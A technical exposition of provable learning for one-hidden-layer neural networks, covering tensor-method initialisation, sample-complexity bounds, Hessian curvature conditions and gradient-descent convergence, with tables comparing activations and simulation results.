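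The subspace and tensor steps also work for sigmoid and tanh, and the error bounds of Zhong and colleagues for those steps cover both. But their initialisation theorem applies only to homogeneous activations, because they had no general method for the final step. With a homogeneous activation, every output weight can be taken as $\pm1$, so the size of $z_i$ depends only on the length of $w_i$, and taking a root recovers that length. Without homogeneity, the size of the output weight is a separate unknown, and the linear system gives only the product $v_i\,m_{1,i}$.

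The erf activation from the table is an example of this confusion. Its first coefficient is $\sigma/\sqrt{1+2\sigma^2}$ for a weight vector of length $\sigma$. A neuron with length 1 and output weight 1 therefore contributes 0.577 to the first moment, the same as one with length 0.5 and output weight 1.414.

The third moment distinguishes the two neurons. The ratio $m_3/m_1$ equals $-2\sigma^2/(1+2\sigma^2)$, which is −0.67 for the first neuron and −0.33 for the second. Because this ratio falls steadily as the length grows, the learner could compute the length from it and then solve for the output weight. The restriction to homogeneous activations therefore reflects the lack of a general method, though methods can be found for particular activations.

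*Guaranteed Recovery of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks via Cross Entropy* (Fu, Chi and Liang, 2018) extends the guarantee to sigmoid and tanh. It replaces homogeneity with a condition on the curvature of the activation near the true weights. The teacher averages its $k$ neurons, so every output weight is known to be $1/k$ and cannot be confused with the length of a neuron's weight vector.

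## How many examples bring the estimate close to the true weights

With exact moments, the procedure returns the teacher's weights exactly. With $n$ examples, the learner has only averages over those examples, so every moment contains sampling error, and later steps can magnify it. Zhong and colleagues bound the combined effect for homogeneous activations that have the non-zero moments the algorithm needs. For any $\varepsilon$ between 0 and 1 and any $t\ge1$, if

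$$n\;\ge\;\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}\cdot\mathrm{poly}(t,k,\kappa,\log d),$$

then with probability at least $1-d^{-\Omega(t)}$ the algorithm returns weights $\hat W$ and output weights $\hat v_i$ that satisfy, up to the order of the neurons,

$$\|\hat W-W\|_F\le\varepsilon\cdot\mathrm{poly}(k,\kappa)\,\|W\|_F,\qquad \hat v_i=v_i\ \text{ for every } i.$$

The Frobenius norm $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, so the theorem bounds the relative error of all the weights together. The two "poly" terms stand for different polynomials, which the theorem does not specify. The exponent $\Omega(t)$ is at least a constant times $t$, so a larger $t$ gives a smaller chance of failure.

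The final error is $\varepsilon$ times a polynomial. To get a relative error of 10%, a learner must set $\varepsilon$ to 0.1 divided by that polynomial, which multiplies $n$ by the square of the polynomial. Halving the error takes four times as many examples. However, the estimate only has to fall within the basin, whose radius does not depend on $d$, so the target error stays fixed as $d$ grows, and $n$ grows in proportion to $d$, up to logarithmic factors.

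The proof splits the error in each direction into two parts. If $\hat a_i$ is the estimate of the neuron's $k$ coordinates in the estimated subspace, with its sign corrected, then

$$\|\bar w_i-V\hat a_i\|\le\|\bar w_i-VV^\top\bar w_i\|+\|V^\top\bar w_i-\hat a_i\|.$$

The first term on the right is the part of the weight direction outside the estimated subspace, and it depends on the second moment. The other term is the error inside the subspace, which comes from the compressed tensor.

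### Why a $d\times d$ matrix needs only about $d$ examples

A number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough to estimate the eigenvectors of the second moment, because their accuracy depends on the spectral norm of the error matrix, which is only of order $\sqrt{d/n}$. The second moment has about $d^2/2$ distinct entries, and with $n$ examples each has an error of order $1/\sqrt n$, but along any single direction most of these errors cancel. The Frobenius norm adds the squared errors without cancellation, so it is of order $d/\sqrt n$ and is small only if $n$ is much larger than $d^2$.

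The matrix Bernstein inequality makes this precise. Let $Z_1,\dots,Z_n$ be independent random symmetric $d\times d$ matrices with the same distribution and mean zero. Suppose that none has spectral norm above $R$, and let $\sigma^2=\|\mathbb{E}[Z_j^2]\|$. Then

$$\Pr\Big[\Big\|\frac1n\sum_j Z_j\Big\|\ge s\Big]\le 2d\,\exp\!\Big(-\frac{ns^2/2}{\sigma^2+Rs/3}\Big).$$

*An Introduction to Matrix Concentration Inequalities* (2015) explains the matrix Bernstein inequality by analogy with the ordinary Bernstein inequality for sums of random numbers, since the norm of a sum of random matrices behaves much like a sum of random numbers. The extra factor $d$ in front of the exponential increases the number of examples needed by only a factor of $\log d$.

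For each example, a neuron contributes the matrix $\phi(w\cdot x)(xx^\top-I)$. The square of $xx^\top$ is $\|x\|^2xx^\top$, and $\|x\|^2$ is close to $d$, so $\sigma^2$ is about $d$ times the average of $\phi^2$. This factor of $d$ is the source of the single power of $d$ in the theorem. For one squared-ReLU neuron with a weight vector of length 1, the average of $\phi^2$ is 1.5, so the error is of order $\sqrt{1.5\,d/n}$. With 100 examples per dimension, this expression equals about 0.12, compared with a signal eigenvalue of 1.

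Gaussian inputs are unbounded, so no bound $R$ exists and the inequality in *User-friendly tail bounds for sums of random matrices* (2010) does not apply directly. Zhong and colleagues therefore choose a threshold that a single matrix exceeds with probability at most $\gamma$, and replace any larger matrix with zero. This changes the sample average only if some example exceeds the threshold, which has probability at most $n\gamma$. It also shifts the expectation by at most $\sqrt\gamma$ times the matrix's root-mean-square size along a fixed direction. Gaussian tails fall so fast that a threshold of $d$ times a power of $\log d$ makes both effects negligible.

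Large labels still matter in practice. Among a million examples in 10,000 dimensions, the largest label from that squared-ReLU neuron is typically about 24. That one example adds an eigenvalue of about $24\,d/n=0.24$, twice the 0.12 above, in the direction of its own input. Preprocessing functions, which a later section covers, can limit such labels.

Up to logarithmic factors, the number of examples required for each neuron is $d/\varepsilon^2$ times the square of the ratio $\|w_i\|^p/|m_{2,i}|$, where $p$ is the degree of homogeneity. The ratio appears without the square in the lemma for $M_2$, but it is squared in that lemma's proof and in the lemma that summarises all the cases. For a homogeneous activation the ratio is a constant, equal to 1 for the squared ReLU.

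### From matrix error to subspace error

A small error in the matrix can still mean a large error in its eigenvectors if the signal eigenvalues are small too. The Davis–Kahan theorem describes the trade-off. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, proved a version that needs a gap only between eigenvalues of the true matrix, which suits this problem because the true eigenvalues outside the signal subspace are exactly zero. In the form that *Robust and Differentially Private Principal Component Analysis* (2025) uses, the largest angle $\Theta$ between the true and estimated eigenspaces satisfies

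$$\sin\Theta\le\frac{2\,\|\hat M-M\|}{\text{gap}},$$

where the gap separates the last eigenvalue kept from the first one discarded.

The two-neuron teacher from the previous section had signal eigenvalues 3.69 and −0.69. If the sampling error has spectral norm 0.069, the bound for the first eigenvector is $2(0.069)/3.69$, or about 2 degrees, and the bound for the second is $2(0.069)/0.69=0.2$, or 11.5 degrees. The signal eigenvalue smallest in magnitude therefore determines how many examples the learner needs. Zhong and colleagues assume that the sampling error is at most a tenth of that magnitude, as it is here. They bound the subspace error by a constant times the ratio of the sampling error to that magnitude, plus a term for stopping the power method early.

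Conditioning affects the estimate through the same ratio. Two neurons with coefficients $+1$ and weight vectors at an angle $\theta$ give eigenvalues $1+\cos\theta$ and $1-\cos\theta$. Both equal 1 at 90 degrees, but at 10 degrees the smaller one is 0.015. Keeping the same bound on the estimate's angular error then requires a sampling error about 66 times smaller, which takes over 4,000 times as many examples. In general, the smallest signal eigenvalue is at least one over a polynomial in $k$ and $\kappa$, so the polynomial sample size in the theorem already covers the extra examples.

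### Why compression removes the cubic cost

According to Zhong and colleagues, estimating the full third-order tensor takes on the order of $d^3/\varepsilon^2$ examples. Counting entries gives the same figure, since each of the $d^3$ entries has an error of order $1/\sqrt n$ and the total error is therefore of order $\sqrt{d^3/n}$. The compressed tensor $R_3$ has only $k^3$ entries, which are moments of the $k$-dimensional Gaussian vector $V^\top x$. The other $d-k$ coordinates of the input could enter the average only through the label, which depends only on the input's component in the signal subspace.

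This argument treats $V$ as fixed, which is why the algorithm uses separate examples for the subspace and the tensor. *Learning Mixtures of Low-Rank Models* (2020) gives the same reason for splitting the data in a tensor method for mixed linear regression, in which each label comes from one of several unknown linear functions. Zhong and colleagues took their compression idea from work on that problem, where it also greatly reduced the number of examples needed. *Solving a Mixture of Many Random Linear Equations by Tensor Decomposition* (2016) needed order $d/\varepsilon^2$ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, whereas an earlier method that ran a regression in $d^3$ dimensions needed order $d^6$, though the two methods made different assumptions about the inputs.

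The tensor step needs only a rough estimate of the subspace. The lemmas require the projectors onto the true and estimated subspaces to differ by at most 1/4 in spectral norm, so the projection of each unit vector $\bar w_i$ onto the estimated subspace has length at least 3/4. To bound the sampling error, Zhong and colleagues flatten $R_3$ into a $k\times k^2$ matrix and apply their Bernstein inequality again. The variance is of order $k^2$, and the number of examples needed is $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ times a power of $\log d$. The logarithm of $d$ appears only because they want the failure probability to be as small as $d^{-t}$, rather than the $k^{-t}$ that the tensor's dimensions would naturally give.

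The paper's overview of the sample complexity gives this sample requirement as order $k^3$, which is what counting entries would give, but the detailed lemmas and the proof of the theorem establish $k^2$. The theorem holds either way because it does not specify its polynomial in $k$.

The table below compares the costs, leaving out constants, logarithms and the common factor $1/\varepsilon^2$.

| Moment | Entries | Examples | For $d=100$, $k=5$ |
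|---|---|---|---|
| Full third-order tensor | $d^3$ | $d^3$ | 1,000,000 |
| Second moment (subspace) | $d^2$ | $d$ | 100 |
| Compressed tensor (directions) | $k^3$ | $k^2$ or $k^3$ | 25 or 125 |
| First moment (lengths and signs) | $d$ | $d$ | 100 |

The $d^3$ figure is somewhat higher than necessary. The flattening argument also works without compression, with $d$ in place of $k$, and would then give $d^2$, or 10,000 in the example. Compression still greatly reduces the number of examples needed, but part of the improvement from $d^3$ to $d$ comes from measuring the error in a better norm. The reduction also shrinks as the network widens. With $d=100$, estimating the compressed tensor takes more examples than estimating the subspace once $k$ exceeds 10, even using the $k^2$ figure for the tensor.

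### From the compressed tensor to the weights

The decomposition step turns an error in the tensor into an error in the directions. The bound of Kuleshov and colleagues multiplies the tensor error by a factor that is inversely proportional to the square of the smallest coefficient in the decomposition and grows as two directions approach each other. For squared-ReLU neurons, the coefficient is proportional to the squared length of the weight vector. Halving the length of one neuron's weight vector therefore divides its coefficient by four and can make the error bound about 16 times larger. Kuleshov and colleagues call this sensitivity to the weakest component unavoidable for non-orthogonal factors.

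Their theorem also requires far more random vectors than people use in practice. For five nearly orthogonal directions and a 10% chance of failure, the stated condition comes to about 160,000 vectors, while Zhong and colleagues used 100.

The two linear systems for lengths and signs magnify the errors again. The system that determines the output signs multiplies the direction error by $k^3\kappa^8$, which is 32,000 when $k=5$ and $\kappa=2$. The proof therefore guarantees the signs only when the directions inside the subspace are accurate to about one part in 32,000. Reaching accuracy $\varepsilon$ takes $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ examples, so this requires more than $10^{10}$ examples. The theorem shows how the required number of examples grows with $d$, but it is useless for choosing a sample size.

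### What the simulations found

The simulations of Zhong and colleagues used these values, $k=5$ and $\kappa=2$, with the squared ReLU as the activation. The singular values of $W$ were evenly spaced from 1 to 2, and each output weight was $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. They varied the dimension from 10 to 100 in steps of 10 and the sample size from 1,000 to 10,000 in steps of 1,000, and ran ten trials for each combination.

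Each run computed the spectral estimate and then applied gradient descent with step size 0.02. The smallest $n$ at which all ten runs succeeded by the 1% criterion described earlier was roughly proportional to $d$. The theory requires fresh examples at every gradient step, but the runs reused the same examples and still succeeded.

That experiment tests both stages together. In another, Zhong and colleagues measured the spectral estimate alone, averaging the worst neuron's relative error over ten trials. The number of examples needed for a given error again rose roughly in proportion to $d$. They also flagged settings in which a trial got the signs wrong, but they compared only the sum of the estimated output weights with the true sum. This check would miss a trial that swapped the signs of one positive and one negative neuron.

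These results are good evidence that the required $n$ does not grow quadratically with $d$, since it would then have quadrupled with every doubling of $d$. They cannot rule out a logarithmic factor, because the dimension varies only tenfold and the grid of sample sizes is coarse. They also cover only one activation, the squared ReLU, for which the analysis does not need its weakest assumption.

### The hidden cost of a random probe vector

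The weakest assumption is that the overlap $u\cdot\bar w_i$ of the probe vector with each neuron is a constant, because for a uniformly random $u$ the overlap shrinks as $d$ grows. Chen, Dou and colleagues (2023) prove in *Learning Narrow One-Hidden-Layer ReLU Networks* that with probability at least 9/10 every overlap is at least a constant times $1/(k\sqrt d)$. They also show that the overlaps are typically no larger than order $\sqrt{\log k/d}$. Their algorithm can tolerate this loss of signal because its complexity is already a high power of $d$, but a claim that the number of examples grows linearly in $d$ would no longer hold.

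The squared ReLU never requires a probe vector, and the ReLU requires one only for the compressed tensor. The number of examples needed for that step is $k^2/\varepsilon^2$ divided by the squared overlap. If the probe vector $u$ is uniformly random, the squared overlap is about $1/d$, so the step needs about $k^2d/\varepsilon^2$ examples. This is still linear in $d$, so the theorem's dependence on $d$ holds for the ReLU even if the learner doesn't try to find a better $u$.

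Drawing $u$ from the estimated subspace raises the typical squared overlap to about $1/k$, which reduces the number of examples the tensor step needs to about $k^3/\varepsilon^2$. For $d=10{,}000$ and $k=5$, the count falls from 250,000 to 125, again without constants and the factor $1/\varepsilon^2$. Anandkumar, Hsu and Kakade had already suggested this choice for a similar step in learning topic models, in *A Method of Moments for Mixture Models and Hidden Markov Models* (2012). Their algorithm finds a $k$-dimensional subspace from pairs of words, then draws the vector for the third-order moment at random from that subspace.

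Sigmoid, tanh and erf are the difficult cases, because the learner needs $u$ to find the subspace in the first place. The matrix is $M_3(\cdot,\cdot,u)$, and each example contributes

$$y\,\big[(u\cdot x)(xx^\top-I)-ux^\top-xu^\top\big].$$

Its sampling error has spectral norm of order $\sqrt{d/n}$ whatever the direction of $u$, while the signal from neuron $i$ is proportional to $u\cdot\bar w_i$. The lemma for this case accordingly has the squared overlap in the denominator:

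$$n\;\gtrsim\;\frac{d}{\varepsilon^2\,m_{3,i}^2\,(u\cdot\bar w_i)^2},$$

up to logarithms and a factor for the size of the neuron's output. Putting in $(u\cdot\bar w_i)^2\approx1/d$ gives about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$. For 10,000 dimensions, the count rises from $10^4$ to $10^8$. A longer probe vector would not help, because it would scale the signal and the noise equally.

The initialisation theorem excludes sigmoid, tanh and erf because they are not homogeneous, but the problem still affects at least one activation it covers. The activation $z|z|$ is homogeneous and odd, with $m_2=m_4=0$ and $m_1=m_3=1.6$, and it meets all the theorem's conditions. The subspace step for this activation needs a probe vector, and if that vector is chosen uniformly at random, the proof supports a sample bound of order $d^2$ rather than $d$. The extension by Fu and colleagues to sigmoid neurons is more vulnerable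 to the problem, because it uses the same initialisation and its bound, which is linear in $d$, also requires a probe vector whose overlaps do not shrink with $d$.

### A better probe from the first moment

A simple repair may be to estimate the first moment, $M_1=\sum_i v_im_{1,i}\bar w_i$, from a separate batch of examples and use the estimate's direction as $u$. For all these odd activations, $M_1$ is non-zero and lies in the signal subspace. The estimate's error has length of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, so a number of examples proportional to $d$ is enough to put a constant fraction of $u$ inside the signal subspace. Zhong and colleagues do not propose this repair, and the argument is derived from their formulas, not taken from a published theorem.

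If the teacher has $k$ orthogonal neurons that contribute equally to $M_1$, every overlap is about $1/\sqrt k$, and the subspace step needs about $kd/\varepsilon^2$ examples. With $d=10{,}000$ and $k=5$, the factor $kd$ is 50,000 instead of $10^8$. The first-moment probe therefore restores linear scaling in $d$ for such a teacher.

Using $M_1$ as the probe vector $u$ can fail for other teachers. Take $\bar w_1=(1,0)$ and $\bar w_2=(-0.6,0.8)$, with contributions of 0.6 and 1 to the first moment. Then $M_1=(0,0.8)$ is orthogonal to $\bar w_1$, so the first neuron disappears from $M_3(\cdot,\cdot,u)$. We can still recover $\bar w_2$ from this matrix, and it spans the plane with $M_1$. A new probe vector drawn at random from that plane has a non-zero overlap with both neurons.

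With exact moments, repeating this step always works if the weight vectors are linearly independent and no coefficient is zero. Each round starts with a subspace that contains $M_1$, and the learner draws $u$ at random from it. The learner then uses the matrix $M_3(\cdot,\cdot,u)$ to find the span of all neurons that are not orthogonal to the subspace, and adds this span to it. Subtracting those neurons' contributions from $M_1$ leaves a combination of the missing neurons that lies in the enlarged subspace. This remainder is nonzero because the weight vectors are linearly independent, so it cannot be orthogonal to every missing neuron, and the next round adds at least one more. At least one missing neuron has an overlap of $1/(\kappa\sqrt k)$ or more with the remainder's direction, a bound that does not depend on $d$. The learner has the whole signal subspace after at most $k$ rounds.

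*The Generative Leap* (2025) describes the same kind of recursion for functions that depend on a few directions, using the directions already found to help find the rest. It defines the information leap exponent as the highest moment order that any step requires. The procedure above starts at order 1, and each later round is effectively order 2 because a known direction fills one of the three slots of $M_3$.

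The finite-sample case is less certain. A neuron may be almost orthogonal to the current subspace, so its signal is nonzero but not clearly above the noise, and errors from one round carry over into the next. For fixed $k$ and a fixed, well-conditioned teacher, the number of examples should still grow linearly with $d$, because none of the relevant overlaps shrinks as $d$ grows. But the constant could grow quickly with the number of rounds, and a proof would have to bound that growth.

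## From the estimate to the exact weights by gradient descent

Once a spectral estimate lies in the basin, gradient descent can refine it much more efficiently than the spectral method can. The size of the basin and the speed of convergence inside it both depend on the curvature of the loss near the true weights.

### Curvature at the true weights

The Hessian of the loss is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to all $dk$ weights of the student. Each eigenvalue is the curvature of the loss along the corresponding eigenvector. Strong convexity means that the smallest eigenvalue stays above some $m>0$.

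Suppose each student vector starts at $w_i$ and moves in a direction $a_i$, with $\sum_i\|a_i\|^2=1$. With unlimited data, the curvature of the loss along this movement is

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\sum_{i=1}^k v_i\,\phi'(w_i\cdot x)\,(a_i\cdot x)\Big)^2\Big].$$

The sum inside the square is the first-order change in the student's output. The second derivative of the activation does not appear because it is multiplied by the prediction error, which is zero at the true weights. The curvature in a given direction is therefore zero only if moving the weights in that direction leaves the output unchanged to first order.

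Linear and squared activations allow such movements. A linear activation has slope 1 everywhere, so if two neurons have output weight 1, moving one weight vector by $a$ and the other by $-a$ changes nothing. A squared activation has slope $2z$. For two orthogonal weight vectors of length 1, take $a_1=w_2$ and $a_2=-w_1$ (up to scaling). The output then changes by

$$2(w_1\cdot x)(w_2\cdot x)-2(w_2\cdot x)(w_1\cdot x)=0.$$

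This movement begins the rotation that makes it impossible to identify squared neurons individually. In general, the constant and linear parts of the slope can cancel between neurons, so only the rest guarantees positive curvature.

### What ρ measures

Zhong and colleagues express this requirement as a single number. For a weight vector of length $\sigma$ and a standard Gaussian variable $z$, write $s=\phi'(\sigma z)$ for the slope. Then $\rho(\sigma)$ is the smallest of the three terms

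$$\mathbb{E}[s^2]-\mathbb{E}[s]^2-\mathbb{E}[sz]^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[s^2z^2]-\mathbb{E}[sz]^2-\mathbb{E}[sz^2]^2,\qquad \mathbb{E}[s]\,\mathbb{E}[sz^2]-\mathbb{E}[sz]^2.$$

The first term is the mean square of what remains of the slope $\phi'(\sigma z)$ after subtracting its best approximation by a constant plus a multiple of $z$. The second term is the same quantity for $z\,\phi'(\sigma z)$. Together they measure how much of the slope cannot cancel between neurons. The proof uses the third term to control sampling error in the parts of the Hessian that couple two neurons. This term does not affect the curvature at the true weights.

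| Activation | First term | Second term | Third term | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| $z^2$ | 0 | $8\sigma^2$ | $-4\sigma^2$ | $-4\sigma^2$ |
| ReLU | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.091 |
| Squared ReLU | $0.363\sigma^2$ | $2.454\sigma^2$ | $0.273\sigma^2$ | $0.273\sigma^2$ |
| tanh, $\sigma=1$ | 0.098 | 0.049 | 0.147 | 0.049 |

The theory requires $\rho$ to be positive for every $\sigma>0$, so the linear and squared activations fail. Two of these values differ from those printed by Zhong and colleagues, who give $\rho=0$ for the squared activation, which fails with either value, and $0.27\sigma$ for the squared ReLU. The second must be an error, because the slope of the squared ReLU is proportional to $\sigma$ and every term of $\rho$ is quadratic in the slope, so $\rho$ must be proportional to $\sigma^2$.

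For tanh, $\rho$ depends strongly on the length of the weight vector: it is 0.00018 at length 0.1, 0.049 at length 1 and 0.00005 at length 10. It is small for short vectors because tanh is then almost linear, and small for long ones because tanh approaches a step, whose slope is zero almost everywhere. The printed table labels these values "sigmoid", but they belong to tanh. For a sigmoid neuron with a weight vector of length $\sigma$, $\rho$ is one sixteenth of the tanh value at $\sigma/2$, so at length 2 it is only about 0.003.

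The quantity $\rho$ is positive for sigmoid, tanh and erf at every length. Their slopes are even functions, so $\mathbb{E}[sz]=0$. The first two terms are then positive by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, because these slopes are not constant, and the third term is a product of two positive numbers.

The activation's slope must also be non-negative and at most a constant times $|z|^r$ for some $r\ge0$. The exponent $r$ is 0 for the ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, and 1 for the squared ReLU. The activation itself must be either smooth, meaning that its second derivative is bounded, or piecewise linear with finitely many kinks.

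### The radius, the sample size and the curvature bounds

Let $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_k$ be the largest and smallest singular values of $W$, and take $\rho$ at $\sigma_k$. For output weights of $\pm1$, the theorem of Zhong and colleagues covers any student $\hat W$ that satisfies, up to a constant factor,

$$\|\hat W-W\|\le\frac{\rho^2}{k^2\kappa^5\lambda^2\sigma_1^{4r}}\,\|W\|,$$

where the norms are spectral norms. If the number of examples satisfies

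$$n\ge d\cdot\frac{k^2\,\tau\,\kappa^8\lambda^2\sigma_1^{4r}}{\rho^2}\cdot\mathrm{poly}(\log d,t),$$

then with probability at least $1-d^{-\Omega(t)}$ every eigenvalue of the Hessian at $\hat W$ lies between

$$m_0=\Theta\Big(\frac{\rho}{\kappa^2\lambda}\Big)\quad\text{and}\quad M_0=\Theta\big(k\,\sigma_1^{2r}\big).$$

Here $\Theta$ hides constant factors, and $\lambda$ is a second measure of conditioning. It equals 1 for orthogonal weight vectors of equal length and can be exponential in $k$, as a later section explains. The number $\tau$ is $(3\sigma_1/2)^{4r}$ divided by the smallest value of $\rho^2$ for lengths between $\sigma_k/2$ and $3\sigma_1/2$.

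The proof first bounds the curvature at the true weights with unlimited data. It then shows that the Hessian changes little when the student moves a short distance, and that $n$ examples estimate the Hessian well. The last step uses the same matrix Bernstein inequality as the spectral estimate, so the sample size is again proportional to $d$. The input dimension does not affect the radius or the curvature bounds, because all directions outside the signal subspace are statistically alike and adding more of them creates no flatter direction.

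In some cases $\rho$ is exactly the smallest curvature. For three orthogonal ReLU neurons of length 1, for example, the decomposition in the proof shows that the loss is flattest when the three weight vectors rotate together about the axis that makes equal angles with all of them. The curvature along that rotation is 0.091. With squared neurons, the same rotation leaves the loss unchanged, and the ReLU's kink removes this ambiguity.

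The radius contains $\rho^2$ rather than $\rho$ because the theorem also covers piecewise linear activations. When the weight vector of a ReLU neuron moves by a small distance $\delta$, the neuron switches on or off for a fraction of inputs proportional to $\delta$. The proof bounds the resulting change in the Hessian by a multiple of $\sqrt\delta$, so $\delta$ must be smaller than the square of the allowed change. For smooth activations the bound is proportional to $\delta$, so the proof only requires $\delta$ to be at most of order $\rho/(k\kappa^2\lambda\sigma_1^r)$.

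### From curvature to a convergence rate

The curvature bounds lead directly to a convergence rate. Write the student's error $\hat W-W$ as one long vector $e$. The labels have no noise, so the gradient of the loss is zero at the true weights, whatever the sample. The gradient at $\hat W$ therefore equals $He$, where $H$ is the average of the Hessian along the straight line from $W$ to $\hat W$. A gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the error to $e-\eta He$, and its squared length becomes

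$$\|e\|^2-2\eta\,e^\top He+\eta^2\|He\|^2\;\le\;\|e\|^2-(2\eta-\eta^2M_0)\,e^\top He.$$

The inequality holds because no eigenvalue of $H$ exceeds $M_0$, which gives $\|He\|^2\le M_0\,e^\top He$. With $\eta=1/M_0$ the factor in brackets is $1/M_0$, and since $e^\top He\ge m_0\|e\|^2$,

$$\|\hat W_{\text{new}}-W\|_F^2\le\Big(1-\frac{m_0}{M_0}\Big)\|\hat W-W\|_F^2.$$

This is called linear convergence, because the logarithm of the error falls along a straight line. The bound is slightly pessimistic, since the eigenvalues of $I-H/M_0$ lie between 0 and $1-m_0/M_0$, so each step multiplies the squared error by at most $(1-m_0/M_0)^2$.

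For three squared-ReLU neurons with orthogonal weight vectors of length 1, the smallest and largest curvatures at the true weights are 0.363 and 8.65, so the theorem's factor is about 0.958 near those weights. By this bound, reducing a 10% error to one part in a million takes about 540 steps. By the sharper bound, it takes about half as many.

Late in training, most of the remaining error lies in the direction where it shrinks most slowly. *A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (2025) makes the same point for gradient flow, the limit of very small steps, where the smallest non-zero eigenvalue of the Hessian determines the final rate of convergence. In the three-neuron example, the common rotation is the last error to disappear.

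### Why high accuracy becomes cheap

Zhong and colleagues combine the two stages as follows. The learner splits the examples into $T+1$ batches, computes the spectral estimate from the first batch, fixes the output signs, and takes one gradient step with each of the others. If the activation meets the conditions of both stages, then

$$n\ge d\,\log(1/\varepsilon)\cdot\mathrm{poly}(\log d,t,k,\lambda)$$

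examples are enough to make $\|\hat W-W\|_F\le\varepsilon\|W\|_F$ and all output signs correct, with probability at least $1-d^{-\Omega(t)}$. The running time is $nd$ times a polynomial in $k$, $\lambda$ and $\log d$.

The factor $1/\varepsilon^2$ disappears because the spectral estimate only has to reach the fixed accuracy $\varepsilon_0$ that places it in the basin. This takes about $d/\varepsilon_0^2$ examples, whatever the final target $\varepsilon$. The number of gradient steps after that is proportional to $\log(1/\varepsilon)$, and every step uses a batch of the same size. Reducing the error from $10^{-3}$ to $10^{-6}$ with the spectral estimate alone would take a million times as many examples, but with gradient descent it only doubles the number of steps.

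The two stages differ because of their sampling errors. A moment computed from $n$ examples has an error of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, even if the student's weights are already correct. The sampled gradient is exactly zero at the true weights, so its sampling error shrinks as the student's weights approach them. This requires noiseless labels.

### Which activations meet every condition

The spectral stage needs a homogeneous activation to recover the lengths of the weight vectors. The gradient stage needs a bounded second derivative and a positive $\rho$, and few activations have all three properties.

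| Activation | Homogeneous | Bounded second derivative | $\rho>0$ | Full guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | yes | no | yes | no |
| Squared ReLU | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Cubed ReLU | yes | no | yes | no |
| Sigmoid, tanh, erf | no | yes | yes | no |
| $z^2$ | yes | yes | no | no |

These conditions limit the full guarantee to activations equal to $az^2$ for positive $z$ and $-bz^2$ for negative $z$, with $a,b\ge0$ and not both zero. On each side of zero, the second derivative of a homogeneous function of degree $p$ is proportional to $|z|^{p-2}$. It is bounded only if $p=2$ or the function is linear, and the condition on $\rho$ excludes linear functions. The signs follow because the slope must be non-negative. The squared ReLU has $b=0$. Choosing $a=b$ gives a multiple of $z|z|$, for which a random probe vector makes the spectral stage more demanding, as the previous section showed.

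The convergence theorem's most important omission is the ReLU. The curvature theorem covers it, but a positive definite Hessian means less for a ReLU network than for a smooth one. Between kinks, the student's output is linear in its weights, so the sampled loss is an ordinary least-squares loss. Its Hessian therefore has no negative eigenvalues at almost every point, even far from the teacher. The non-convexity comes from jumps in the gradient at the kinks, which the Hessian does not capture. Zhong and colleagues therefore prove convergence only for smooth activations. Later work proved it for the ReLU, even with noisy labels.

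### Fresh examples at every step

The theorem requires a new batch for every gradient step because the curvature bounds hold for a student chosen independently of the examples. For any one such student, the bounds are very unlikely to fail. But every sample could still have some nearby student for which they fail, and gradient descent might reach that student because it uses the sample to compute each step. *Learning Non-overlapping Convolutional Neural Networks with Multiple Kernels* (2017), which proves similar results for convolutional networks, states that the bounds do not amount to local strong convexity in the classical sense. The loss is strongly convex throughout the basin when data is unlimited and the activation is smooth, but with a fixed sample the theorem establishes the curvature only one point at a time.

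The convergence argument for even a single step averages the Hessian over the whole line from the student to the teacher, so applying the theorem at one point is not enough. Zhong and colleagues place $d^{(r+1)/2}$ evenly spaced anchor points on that line ($d$ points for the squared ReLU). The theorem applies to each anchor because both ends of the line, and therefore the anchors, are independent of the new batch. Every other point on the line is close enough to an anchor that their Hessians are nearly the same.

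Covering the whole basin with anchor points would remove the need for fresh batches, but the basin has $dk$ dimensions, so the number of points would be exponential in $dk$. For the theorem to hold at all of them at once, $t$ would have to grow in proportion to $dk$. The required sample size is $d$ times a polynomial in $t$, so it would no longer be linear in $d$.

Fresh batches seem necessary only for the proof, since gradient descent succeeded without them in the simulations of Zhong and colleagues. If the labels were noiseless and the curvature bound held across the whole basin at once, one set of samples would suffice for any accuracy, and the factor $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ would affect only computing time. Fu and colleagues later proved such a bound for class labels.

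### Proved and observed basins

The proved basins are very small. For the teacher in those simulations (squared ReLU, $k=5$, singular values from 1 to 2), the radius formula gives about $10^{-7}$ of $\|W\|$, and the weaker condition for smooth activations gives about $5\times10^{-4}$. The sample-size formula gives about $10^{12}$ examples per input dimension, ignoring logarithmic factors. All three figures omit unknown constants. The simulations succeeded with at most 1,000 examples per dimension. Even at 1,000, the sampling error $\sqrt{d/n}$ is about 0.03, so gradient descent almost certainly started outside the proved basin.

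Two ReLU neurons at right angles show a similar gap. With weight vectors of length 1, the formula gives a radius of about 0.2%. Sandbrink and colleagues found that gradient flow reached the global minimum from every starting point on their grid when both output weights were positive. When the output weights had opposite signs, the local minima described earlier trapped some runs at every teacher angle they tested. The proved radius is the same in both cases because it depends on the size of the output weights, not their signs.

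The most direct comparison comes from *Quotient Dynamics, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Positive Quadratic Networks* (Cheng, 2026). The teacher has $k$ squared neurons with output weights of 1, and the method recovers $WW^\top$, which gives the neurons up to a rotation. Since the loss is flat along rotations, Cheng measures the student's distance from the nearest rotated copy of the teacher and considers curvature only in the remaining directions, where it is positive even though squared neurons fail the test based on $\rho$.

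The spectral estimate in this case needs no tensor, because half the second Hermite moment equals $WW^\top$. The learner keeps the $k$ largest positive eigenvalues of its sampled version, factors the result to get starting weights, and runs gradient descent. The experiment used $d=10$ and $k=2$. A $10\times2$ weight matrix has 20 entries, and one angle of rotation is redundant, which leaves 19 free parameters. In general the number is $dk-k(k-1)/2$. Cheng ran 16 trials at each sample size:

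| Examples per free parameter | Examples $n$ | Starts inside the proved basin | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 0% | 12.5% |
| 4 | 76 | 0% | 93.75% |
| 8 | 152 | 0% | 100% |
| 16 | 304 | 0% | 100% |
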